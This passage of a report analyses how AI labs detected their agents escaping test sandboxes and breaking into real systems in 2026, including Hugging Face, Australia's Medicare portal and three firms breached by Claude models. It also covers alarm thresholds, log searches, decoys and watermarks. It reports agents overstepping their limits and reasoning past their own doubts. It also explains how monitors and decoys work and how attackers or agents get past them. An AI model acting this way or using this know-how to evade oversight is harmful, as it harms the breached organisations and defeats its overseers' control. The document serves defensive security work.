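Investigators also had trouble telling harmless leftovers from dangerous ones, because the agents had scattered test code that looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, even though the agents had read private data in only five customer datasets, apparently connected with the hacking tests, and some records of search queries.

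### Pausing unless the alarm is false

The most serious alarms from the monitors that check OpenAI's models' written reasoning and actions page staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June they let the test run.

The cost rule from earlier supports this default. If pausing a test for a day costs $20,000 in delays and idle computers, and a break-in at another company costs $20 million, pausing is cheaper once the chance of a break-in exceeds about 1 in 1,000. The actual incident was probably expensive too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

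Applied to 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 if someone had received a page as soon as the alarm sounded. OpenAI also aims to notify staff of concerning activity within 30 minutes. Even with that delay, the pause would have been due by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the stored secrets.

However, the rule OpenAI describes is for its reasoning monitors, while the alarms of 27 June and 19 July both came from a conventional cybersecurity tool. The company says it is developing a wider set of triggers that will also cover security signals, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders had found both on 27 June.

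The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The port sweep on 27 June was real, but a responder could have classed the alarm as false because hacking was the purpose of the test. To prevent this, the rule has to require responders to check whether the evaluation permitted the agent's specific action, not just whether the action was part of an evaluation. The test should continue only if the action was permitted.

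The number of unnecessary pauses depends on how quickly staff can rule out false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 pages are real and staff can clear 80% of the 90 false ones within half an hour. They would pause 28 tests, 18 of them unnecessarily. If they could clear only half of the false alarms in time, they would pause 45 tests unnecessarily. OpenAI has not published how often the new monitors page staff or how many of those pages are false.

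OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. This would remove the delay at night and at weekends, but an automatic system can also shut down harmless work. OpenSec, a February 2026 study cited by Tech Trenches, tested AI models as incident responders while attackers tried to mislead them. GPT-5.2 took action to contain a threat in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5% of episodes, with a false-positive rate of 45%. All four models tested identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless systems.

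Those models are now well behind the best available, so the figures may overstate the problem. False alarms would also do less harm if the software could only pause a test, because staff could then resume it.

### New sensors and tripwires

OpenAI was already running reasoning monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident. The earlier figure of about seven alarms a day for human review came from monitoring coding agents, so it is not evidence of what a monitor would have found in ExploitGym.

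OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It also requires them for any other use of its more capable Astra-class models with tools.

OpenAI is also adding conventional sensors. Programs on individual machines will look for unusual workloads and for agents that gain new permissions, while network monitoring will look for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual traffic volume. The company wants every research environment to have the same basic monitoring of accounts, networks and the systems that manage its servers. It is also adding tripwires that work like the decoys described earlier, and automated probes that regularly check whether the controls still work.

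If a monitor raises no alarms for a month, either nothing has happened or the monitor is broken. The operator can find out which is more likely by running a daily probe, a harmless simulated escape that the monitor should catch. A monitor with a 50% chance of missing each probe has less than a 1% chance of catching seven in a row, so a week of probes would almost certainly expose the problem.

OpenAI argues that its controls must be independent of one another, and the package server shows why. It supplied software to the agents, had its own internet access and held notes from many separate tests, so a flaw in one program undermined several boundaries at once. Two sensors that relied on that server's records would not have given OpenAI two independent chances to detect the intrusion.

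### How much the new monitoring would have changed

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized". Such reasoning gives a monitor much stronger evidence than a port sweep alone.

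But the company made this judgement in hindsight. During its investigation, it improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so testing them on the same incident cannot show how well they would detect an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate for the improved monitors. In a hacking test, much of the harmless reasoning is about breaking into computers too, so a monitor sensitive enough to catch the escape might also have flagged many permitted attacks.

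A fairer test would replay old evaluations that investigators did not use to improve the monitor, with the escapes mixed in among ordinary hacking attempts. Testers would count both the escapes detected and the false pages, and would need to know how many of those pages staff could resolve within 30 minutes.

Alerting staff earlier does not guarantee that they will stop an intrusion earlier. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the breach, investigated it and let the test continue. The new monitors would have helped only if the staff they alerted had also followed a stricter rule.

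OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, its coding product's counterpart to Anthropic's auto mode. In preliminary experiments on some of the agents' recorded sessions, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had left it and other production safeguards out of the evaluation to measure what the models could do without them.

### How often models cross a boundary

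The right threshold also depends on how often a particular model leaves its sandbox. This rate varied widely between models in Anthropic's November 2026 tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

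Suppose the same monitor, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, checks 1,000 such scenarios for two of these models:

| Model | Boundary crossings | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 31 | 28 | 3 | 10 | 74% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 390 | 351 | 39 | 6 | 98% |

The monitor's alarms are more likely to be correct for Mythos 5 than for Mythos 5.2, but the monitor also misses 13 times as many crossings by Mythos 5. Under the cost rule, the evidence needed to justify an alarm is proportional to (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is about 31 for Mythos 5.2 and 1.6 for Mythos 5. If mistakes are equally harmful for both models, an operator should act on evidence about 20 times weaker when testing Mythos 5. An operator who used one model's threshold for the other would either miss crossings or stop too much harmless work.

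Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so these percentages are not rates for normal use. Serious break-ins are far rarer. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three, or about 1 in 47,000, in which a model had reached the internet and compromised a real organisation.

The base rate also depends on how an operator runs the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often its models attack infrastructure outside their assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products.

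Agents were more likely to use the message board for difficult tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

On 27 June, responders were dealing with a new and unusually persistent model. It was running without the usual safeguards, and some of its tasks may have had no solution. The low rate of trouble in OpenAI's ordinary products was therefore a poor guide to how seriously responders should take the alarm.

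## Unauthorised access discovered late: Claude Mythos Preview and two other cases

OpenAI's responders had alarms to act on before and after the Hugging Face intrusion. In three other cases from 2026, the access was discovered weeks or months later, and no public account mentions an alarm at the organisation whose system was entered.

| Case | Access began | Who noticed, and when | When the affected organisation heard |
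|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, according to the users | Bloomberg, which the users contacted or spoke to; published 21 April | By 21 April |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Email sent 10 September, read the next day |
| Three organisations breached by Claude models | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 23 to 24 July | Notices sent 27 July |

### A restricted model used through a contractor

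Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find unknown security flaws and write programs to exploit them. About 50 organisations received access for defensive work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private chat channel on Discord had used the model regularly since the day of the announcement.

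Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting. The users apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and said they were motivated by curiosity. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had access in April but weaker evidence of when it began or what they did with it.

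*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds, citing the same Bloomberg report, that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, that the group knew the address pattern from an earlier leak at the AI training company Mercor, and that the group still had access. Anthropic was still investigating at that point. Its statement refers to "a report claiming unauthorised access", which suggests that it learned of the group from outside, though it may have had its own suspicions.

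Unauthorised access is hard to detect when it comes through a valid login. The permitted users were looking for security flaws, so even a request to find one would not have looked strange. The number of requests would not have revealed the access either. Suppose a contractor's staff send 20,000 requests a day, and the total normally varies by about 1,500. Five extra people sending 40 requests each would add 200, well within the normal variation.

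Information about the user is more useful. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose there were 5,000 permitted users and five intruders, and 2% of permitted users switched to a new device each week. An alarm for new devices would flag about 100 permitted users along with the five intruders. If 1% of permitted users did something outside their assigned task each week, independently of whether they changed devices, an alarm that required both signs would flag only about one permitted user a week. A new device and a new location would work less well together, because an employee who travels with a new laptop shows both.

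A monitor at Anthropic can use the task being performed to detect unauthorised access only if someone has recorded each contractor's assignment and made it available to the monitor. For example, a company hired to grade a model's answers has no obvious reason to scan software for flaws, so the monitor could flag such a scan as a mismatch.

The simplest control is a list of expected users. If the contractor had no permission to use Mythos, its first request on 7 April would have come from a user not on the list, regardless of how the group found the address. If the contractor did have permission, Anthropic would have needed a list of named people with separate logins. Friends who share one employee's login all appear in the log as that employee, although simultaneous sessions from different cities would reveal the sharing.

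Guessing an address can also leave a trace, because each wrong guess produces an error for a model that does not exist. A single error is probably a typo, but a series of errors for plausible names of an unreleased model is suspicious. This group knew the pattern and may have needed very few attempts.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach of the portal from emails and text messages released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States).

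Without an account or password, the agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program's files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI discovered the access in a review of old training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, about 55 days after the access, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. OpenAI therefore knew about the access for the last 29 days of the 84-day delay, about a third of the total.

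Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted by White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

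The agency then handled the warning slowly. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and they first read it about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A public inbox probably receives many worthless tips, so staff may be slow to notice a true report among them, as with a real alarm in a long queue.

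The portal's records might have revealed the break-in sooner. Unlike an ordinary visitor's request for a statistic, the agent's requests contained instructions for the server. A rule could search the request log for such instructions, and a sensor could detect new files on the server. If the portal also creates files when it prepares reports for visitors, the sensor would need to ignore them, and an attacker could try to disguise a file as one of these.

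Albanese said the agent ran into blocks before it tried other ways to get the information. The agent failed at one agency and succeeded at another, so neither agency's log contained the whole sequence. OpenAI could connect the two attempts because it had a record of the agent's run.

An alarm for every refused request would have been useless to OpenAI, because its review covered billions of runs and websites often block automated requests. A refusal followed by an attempt to run commands on someone else's server is much stronger evidence of unauthorised access.

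OpenAI responded faster to a later discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that on 29 September the company found that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and seen non-public data on past bushfires. OpenAI found the access at least 91 days after it happened, but informed the state government after a 48-hour review.

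Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A reporting duty could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 55 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet found the break-in.

### Anthropic's three breaches

A search of old records did reveal the breaches by Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. It reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs on the first day, stopped all its hacking tests, and had identified all three breaches by the next day.

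The earliest case dated from April, so at least 84 days passed before anyone looked. The search itself took no more than two days. Anthropic already had the evidence but had not searched it for this problem.

The tests ran in an environment supplied by the security company Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. The three breaches took different forms:

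- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. During about an hour online, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's systems.
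- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The three breaches involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Counting each breach as one run would halve this rate.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package, but this did not undo the theft of credentials. Anthropic learned of the breach only from its own search.

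A network log should have been enough to detect all three cases. On machines that are supposed to have no internet access, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is trying to do. An alarm for such connections would have almost no false positives, unlike an alarm for port sweeps or password guessing, which are normal in a hacking test. Before each test, staff could also have tried to open a public website from the test machine and cancelled the test if the page loaded.

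Anthropic says that stricter checks of internet access and live monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The transcripts contained unusually clear evidence. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

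### When the bill raises the alarm

Some intrusions are discovered because they cost the victim money. In LLMjacking, attackers use a stolen access key or an unprotected server to run someone else's AI model anonymously while the owner pays for the computing.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how the security company Symantec studied such attacks by setting up an unprotected fake AI service. The service logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. One set of instructions told the model to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

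Suppose a company normally spends $2,000 a day on a model, with a standard deviation of $300, and sets an alarm at $2,900. If each of those 100,000 steps cost two cents, a hijacker who ran them all in one day would double the bill and trigger the alarm. At the same price, the 200 daily requests in the Mythos example would add $4, too little to notice against the normal daily variation.

A billing alarm can only go off once the billing data arrives. A company that waits for a monthly invoice may discover the hijacking weeks later, while a daily spending limit can stop it on the first day. A hijacker can also stay below the alarm threshold by spreading the work over many victims. Owners who run a model on their own servers aren't invoiced per request, so they have to watch for processors that are busy when nobody should be using them.

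The organisations in the Medicare and Anthropic cases had no such bill to check, because the AI companies paid for the agents' computing.

### What a search of old logs can find

A live alarm checks an event against the rules that exist when it happens, so a later search can catch what the alarm missed by applying knowledge that nobody had at the time. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic knew to search its records for any case where a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed.

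OpenAI is searching more broadly. IT之家's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, quotes the company as saying it is working back through its records month by month. It is looking for models that accessed or changed websites, and for actions involving passwords, API access or other sensitive credentials.

A search can also connect events that happened weeks apart. It can use slower and more expensive methods than a live monitor, because no user is waiting for the result. A false alarm takes a reviewer's time but does not interrupt users' work, so the operator can set a lower threshold.

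OpenAI's search has found many cases of unauthorised access that its alarms missed or its staff did not recognise. By early October, the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports four more cases later that month, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face intrusion remained the most severe case the company had identified.

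Base rates matter in these searches too. If Anthropic had used a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate on its 141,006 runs, it would have had to review about 1,410 false alarms. Spending 15 minutes on each alarm, 22 people could have finished in about two eight-hour days. For two billion runs, the same classifier would produce 20 million false alarms. To reduce these to 2,000, OpenAI would need a false-positive rate of one in a million, which probably requires several rounds of screening.

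A search also depends on what the log contains. Anthropic and OpenAI could reconstruct their agents' actions because they had records of the runs. For the Mythos group, Anthropic could search for requests from the contractor's environment. But it could distinguish the intruders from the contractor's real staff only if someone had recorded the device, the network address or the individual login. If the log identified only the contractor's account, Anthropic would have to guess from the prompts who had sent them.

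### The cost in computing, storage and delay

OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI estimates that one person reading without a break would need about 66 million years to get through it, so AI models do the screening. IANS reports that the review could take months. At $500,000 a day, a 100-day review would cost $50 million, or $1,000 per terabyte.

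Storing the data would cost far less than reviewing it. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, 50 petabytes would cost $1 million a month, the same as two days of the review. But these 50 petabytes are probably only a selection of OpenAI's logs. The database company ClickHouse (2025), which has OpenAI as a customer, wrote that OpenAI was taking in petabytes of log data a day and that the volume was growing by more than 20% a month. At two petabytes a day, 50 petabytes would be 25 days of logs. Growth of 20% a month would make the daily volume almost nine times as large after a year, so a company in this position has to choose which records to keep.

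Deleting records too early can make a search worthless. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would probably have missed the Medicare access, the New South Wales access and the earliest of Anthropic's breaches. If it kept them for 90 days, it would still have lost the record of the New South Wales access before the search reached it. Uber's 13-month retention period would have covered all three.

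The affected organisation needs old logs as well. Services Australia received OpenAI's email 84 days after the break-in. An agency that had deleted its server logs after 60 days could not have used them to check the AI company's claim that no patient records were involved.

Regular searches can reduce the delay. If break-ins are spread evenly over time, then

average delay = half the time between searches + the time each search takes

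With a two-day search every 30 days, the average delay in finding a breach would be 17 days and the longest about 32. On that schedule, Anthropic could have found its earliest breach at least 50 days sooner, provided it was already looking for unexpected internet access. Searching new records daily would be faster, but the company would have to search the old ones again whenever it learned of a new signature. Even a daily search would probably have been too late to protect the 15 systems that ran Claude's package, which was online for only about an hour.

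## Decoy files, planted credentials and watermarks

A decoy can reveal an intruder at first contact, whereas the log searches described above found break-ins weeks or months late. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the company, which makes monitoring software, caught an intruder this way in April 2025. The intruder had exploited a flaw in an automated workflow on the code-sharing site GitHub and copied a set of secrets, then ran TruffleHog, a program that tests access keys, to find out which ones worked. One was a decoy key for Amazon's cloud service, and testing it alerted the security team. The company says it contained the intrusion within minutes. It had planted some decoy keys for the whole organisation and others in individual code repositories, so the alert also showed where the intruder had got in.

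### What sets off a decoy by accident

Because a decoy has no legitimate use, normal work almost never touches it. If half of all leaks involve a decoy, but only one harmless session in 100,000 does, then the decoys would raise about five real alarms and ten false ones a day in the earlier example, which had 10 leaks among a million daily sessions. The monitor in that example caught twice as many leaks but raised 10,000 false alarms.

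Several things can still set off a decoy by accident:

- **Security scanners.** Companies run TruffleHog on their own systems to find exposed keys, and it tests the decoys along with the rest. Thinkst Canary's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that the company, which sells decoys, labels alerts that look like such scans and lets customers mute them.
- **Backups.** The security company Blumira expects false alarms from one of its decoy files only when backup or other software scans the file remotely.
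- **Ordinary applications.** Carbon Black, a security program, hides decoy files on a computer to catch ransomware. Broadcom's *How do I determine which Ransomware Alerts are False Positives?* acknowledges that legitimate applications set them off, and that an update which made the detection less sensitive reduced the problem without ending it.
- **Curious staff.** A handful of employees at Grafana Labs triggered decoys by looking around before the company had announced them. Announcing decoys reduces such alarms but can also warn a dishonest employee.

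Muting a whole category of alerts is risky. The intruder at Grafana Labs used TruffleHog too, so a company that ignored every TruffleHog alert could have missed the break-in. It is safer to ignore only scans from the company's own scanner at the scheduled time.

False alarms also increase with the number of decoys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants two million planted credentials and similar decoys in use. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of being triggered by accident, they would produce 20 false alarms a day across the country.

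Voris, Boggs and Stolfo write in *Lost in Translation* that decoys in prominent places catch more intruders but also get in the way of more employees, and that a convincing decoy wastes more of an employee's time. They suggest writing decoys in a language nobody at the company uses. Staff would recognise the files as fake, while an intruder would have to copy the text out to translate it. They tested how well translation disguised text from five online articles, but did not test the decoys on staff or intruders. The idea probably works less well against an AI agent that reads many languages, because the agent would not need to send the text to a translation service.

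### NVIDIA's decoy model file

NVIDIA's decoy, introduced earlier, is a working model file with a few lines of extra code. An engineer sets it up in three steps:

1. The engineer registers a unique internet hostname with Thinkst and attaches a note saying where the decoy will be.
2. A program inserts code into a copy of a model file that makes any computer loading the file look up that hostname.
3. The engineer gives the file a tempting name and stores it where authorised users are unlikely to open it.

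The model still works for whoever loads it. Thinkst's server registers the lookup and alerts the engineer, whose note identifies the file. The lookup uses DNS, the system that translates hostnames into numerical addresses, so the alert works even if the computer cannot open web pages, according to Thinkst Canary's *What are Canarytokens?*. The alert fails on a computer with no outside connection, a weakness that *WiP* (2024) notes for decoy files in general.

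The method works only with Pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads a file, and with formats built on it. These include .pkl files and some files from the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and NumPy. Attackers can use the same feature to hide malicious code in a model, so NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors where possible. A lone Pickle file might look suspicious in a company that has switched entirely to safetensors. The company could instead set its storage system to raise an alarm when anyone downloads the decoy. That works for any format, and the alarm may come long before anyone loads the file.

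### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose a folder holds 100 files, five of them decoys, and an intruder opens 20 files at random. The intruder escapes only if all five decoys are among the 80 unopened files. The chance that the first decoy is among them is 80/100. If it is, the chance for the second is 79/99, and so on. Therefore

chance of detection = 1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) = 68%

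The chance rises with the number of decoys and with the number of files the intruder opens:

| Decoys among 100 files | Intruder opens 5 files | Intruder opens 20 files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 68% |
| 10 | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 68% | 99% |

Few intruders choose files at random. If this one recognised and skipped four of the five decoys, one decoy would remain among 96 files, and the chance of detection would fall from 68% to 21%. An intruder who already knew which file to take would open no decoys.

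Mass-produced decoys are easier to recognise. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that generic fakes, unlike real credentials, do not reflect an organisation's own naming habits and systems, and that scanning software can look for the difference. Grafana Labs reports that the scanner TruffleHog recognises some free decoy keys without testing them, so the keys never raise an alarm. The company paid for a version that TruffleHog did not recognise, and it advises against decoy names like "CANARY_TOKEN_AWS".

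The same problem arises when an operator plants fake credentials in the text an AI agent reads. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives a formula for an attacker who makes the agent reveal one credential at random:

chance of detection = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *m* is the number of real credentials, *k* the number of fakes, and *β* the chance that the monitor misses a fake in the agent's answer. With three real credentials, seven fakes and a 10% miss rate, the chance of detection is 63%. If labels such as "production database" reveal which credentials are real, the chance of detection drops to almost zero. The researchers therefore keep the working credentials in a separate store for the agent's tools and generate fakes that match the character patterns of real ones.

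Convincing decoys can cause false alarms. A website can store several decoy passwords beside each user's real one and raise an alarm when someone tries to log in with a decoy. An intruder who knows the user's password on another site may be able to tell which one is real. But if the decoys closely resemble the real password, an outsider who never broke in may guess one and set off the alarm. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) compared methods of generating decoy passwords and found none that clearly kept both missed break-ins and false alarms low.

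### Decoys against AI agents

AI agents may not explore a system the way a human intruder would. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set up a mock records service with a real flaw, a page that revealed a working key. In two sessions with decoys elsewhere on the service, an agent running a small model took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then closed the leak and put a fake key in its place. A second, smaller model attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each:

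| Version | Records stolen | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fake key added detection but no prevention, which came entirely from closing the leak. The test covered only 20 sessions, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The agent's instructions also specified where to look, which made it more likely to encounter the fake key.

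In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key visited the page, used the fake key it found there and lost its access. This undermines the assumption that legitimate users never touch a decoy. The Uber agent that went looking for keys after its certificate expired could have set off a decoy in the same way. An alarm would still have been useful, because the agent was exceeding its task, but a response team looking for an intruder would have found none. Companies such as OpenAI that place tripwires around their own agents have to allow for alarms set off by either an intruder or a legitimate agent.

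Ghifiardi recommends responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as blocking one client for 15 minutes. In a test on a cloud server, the system refused an attacker's request within 303 milliseconds of the attacker starting to log in to a decoy, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, used decoys to divert attackers as well as detect them. Before an attack, AI agents study an application and plan fake pages and credentials for it. Once a client touches a decoy or sends an attack to a part of the application that the plan marks as risky, a router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy. The researchers tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions:

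| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised without decoys | Real system compromised with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in the design | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs with decoys on the first set of tasks were invalid, so the zero comes from 31 runs. In about half of its runs against the defended systems, ARTEX still broke into the isolated copy. The defence had redirected these attacks but not stopped them, and a request that succeeded before the router identified the attacker would have reached the real system. The router also reacted to attack patterns, so the results do not show how much the decoys achieved alone. In a real service, an attacker could start again under a new identity.

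ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with decoys, despite its instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In five of those 30 tasks, it correctly reported another item as a decoy.

Decoys seem to protect less reliably when attackers can still reach the real vulnerability. Roh and colleagues cite AgentTrap, a 2026 system that places fake pages beside the vulnerable one. It reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. They also cite AgentSnare, which draws attackers towards a fake machine and had no reported successful attacks on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. The two systems faced different tests, so their results can't be compared directly.

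Attackers can also teach their agents to recognise decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attack agent called Rouxii correctly identified decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, and in 19% when they did not. If those rates applied to the five decoys among 100 files, and the agent skipped every decoy it recognised, listing the clues would reduce the chance of detection from about 60% to 3%.

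### Planted strings that reveal a leak afterwards

The owner of a planted string can search for it later in a chatbot's answers, on a website or in incoming mail, so the string does not need to send an alert.

| Where the owner plants it | What a match proves | How to exclude chance |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model, or a search tool it uses, has received text from that source | Use a long random string, or require several matches from the same copy |
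| A model's hidden instructions | Part of the instructions has got out | Use a long random string that appears nowhere else |
| Customer records | Someone has used a copy of the list | Give a fake customer an address that nobody could guess or already have |

A string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 18 quintillion possible values. Even if the owner compared it with a trillion unrelated strings of the same kind, the chance of an accidental match would be about 1 in 18 million. A match does not identify who took the text, but the owner can narrow the search by planting a different string in each copy.

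Seiden, Kim and colleagues used this approach to trace how web pages reach chatbots (*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, 2026). They set up 20 websites about fictitious people and companies. Each visiting program received its own version of ten details, such as a home town or a favourite food. The researchers then asked chatbots about the sites and checked which program's version appeared in the answers.

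Ordinary words like these can match by chance. Each detail had at least 1,000 possible values, so the researchers estimated the chance of one accidental match at about 1 in 1,000 and of two at 1 in a million. They ignored any program linked to a chatbot by only one detail on one site. They also discarded numbers, words that formed part of longer planted phrases, and values they had accidentally given to two visitors.

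The one-in-a-million figure is the chance of matching one particular visitor's version, but each site had an average of 592 visitors. If a chatbot made up two details from lists of 1,000 values, the chance that the pair would match at least one visitor's version is closer to 1 in 1,700. An owner making a serious accusation should therefore require more than two matches.

Several chatbots repeated details that the researchers had given only to search engines' crawlers. A match therefore shows that the text reached a chatbot, but the chatbot's developer may have obtained it through another company. These tests covered web search, so they do not show that the text was in the models' training data. To test for that, the text's owner would have to question a model with its search tool switched off. Finding no match proves little in either case, because a chatbot may leave out or round a detail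 it has received.

To detect leaks of hidden instructions, an operator can plant a string in them and scan each answer for it before sending the answer. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* did this with fake credentials and reported no misses or false alarms, but only on a small set of test cases. An attacker could evade the scan by asking the model to translate or paraphrase its instructions and leave out the string.

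Fake customer records can reveal misuse by people who have permission to see the list. *WiP* describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who could earn extra by improperly passing loan applicants to a private lender. Fake applications made up 20% of the list, and the researchers detected all of the misuse. They had made the fakes more tempting by giving them large commissions. A banker who passed on ten applicants at random from a long list with that share of fakes would have about an 89% chance of including at least one.

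### A watermark in stolen weights

Brown and colleagues hide a 128-bit watermark in each copy of a model's weights. The watermark records when and where the company made the copy, for instance in which data centre or on which server. If the company finds a stolen copy, it can read the watermark to find out where the theft happened. The watermark does not block, slow or report the theft.

To embed the label, the company adds check bits that help correct later errors. It then spreads the bits across many randomly chosen weights by making tiny changes to them. If *σ* is the typical variation among the layer's weights and *R* the number of weights chosen, the size of each change is

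*γ* = 6*σ* / √*R*

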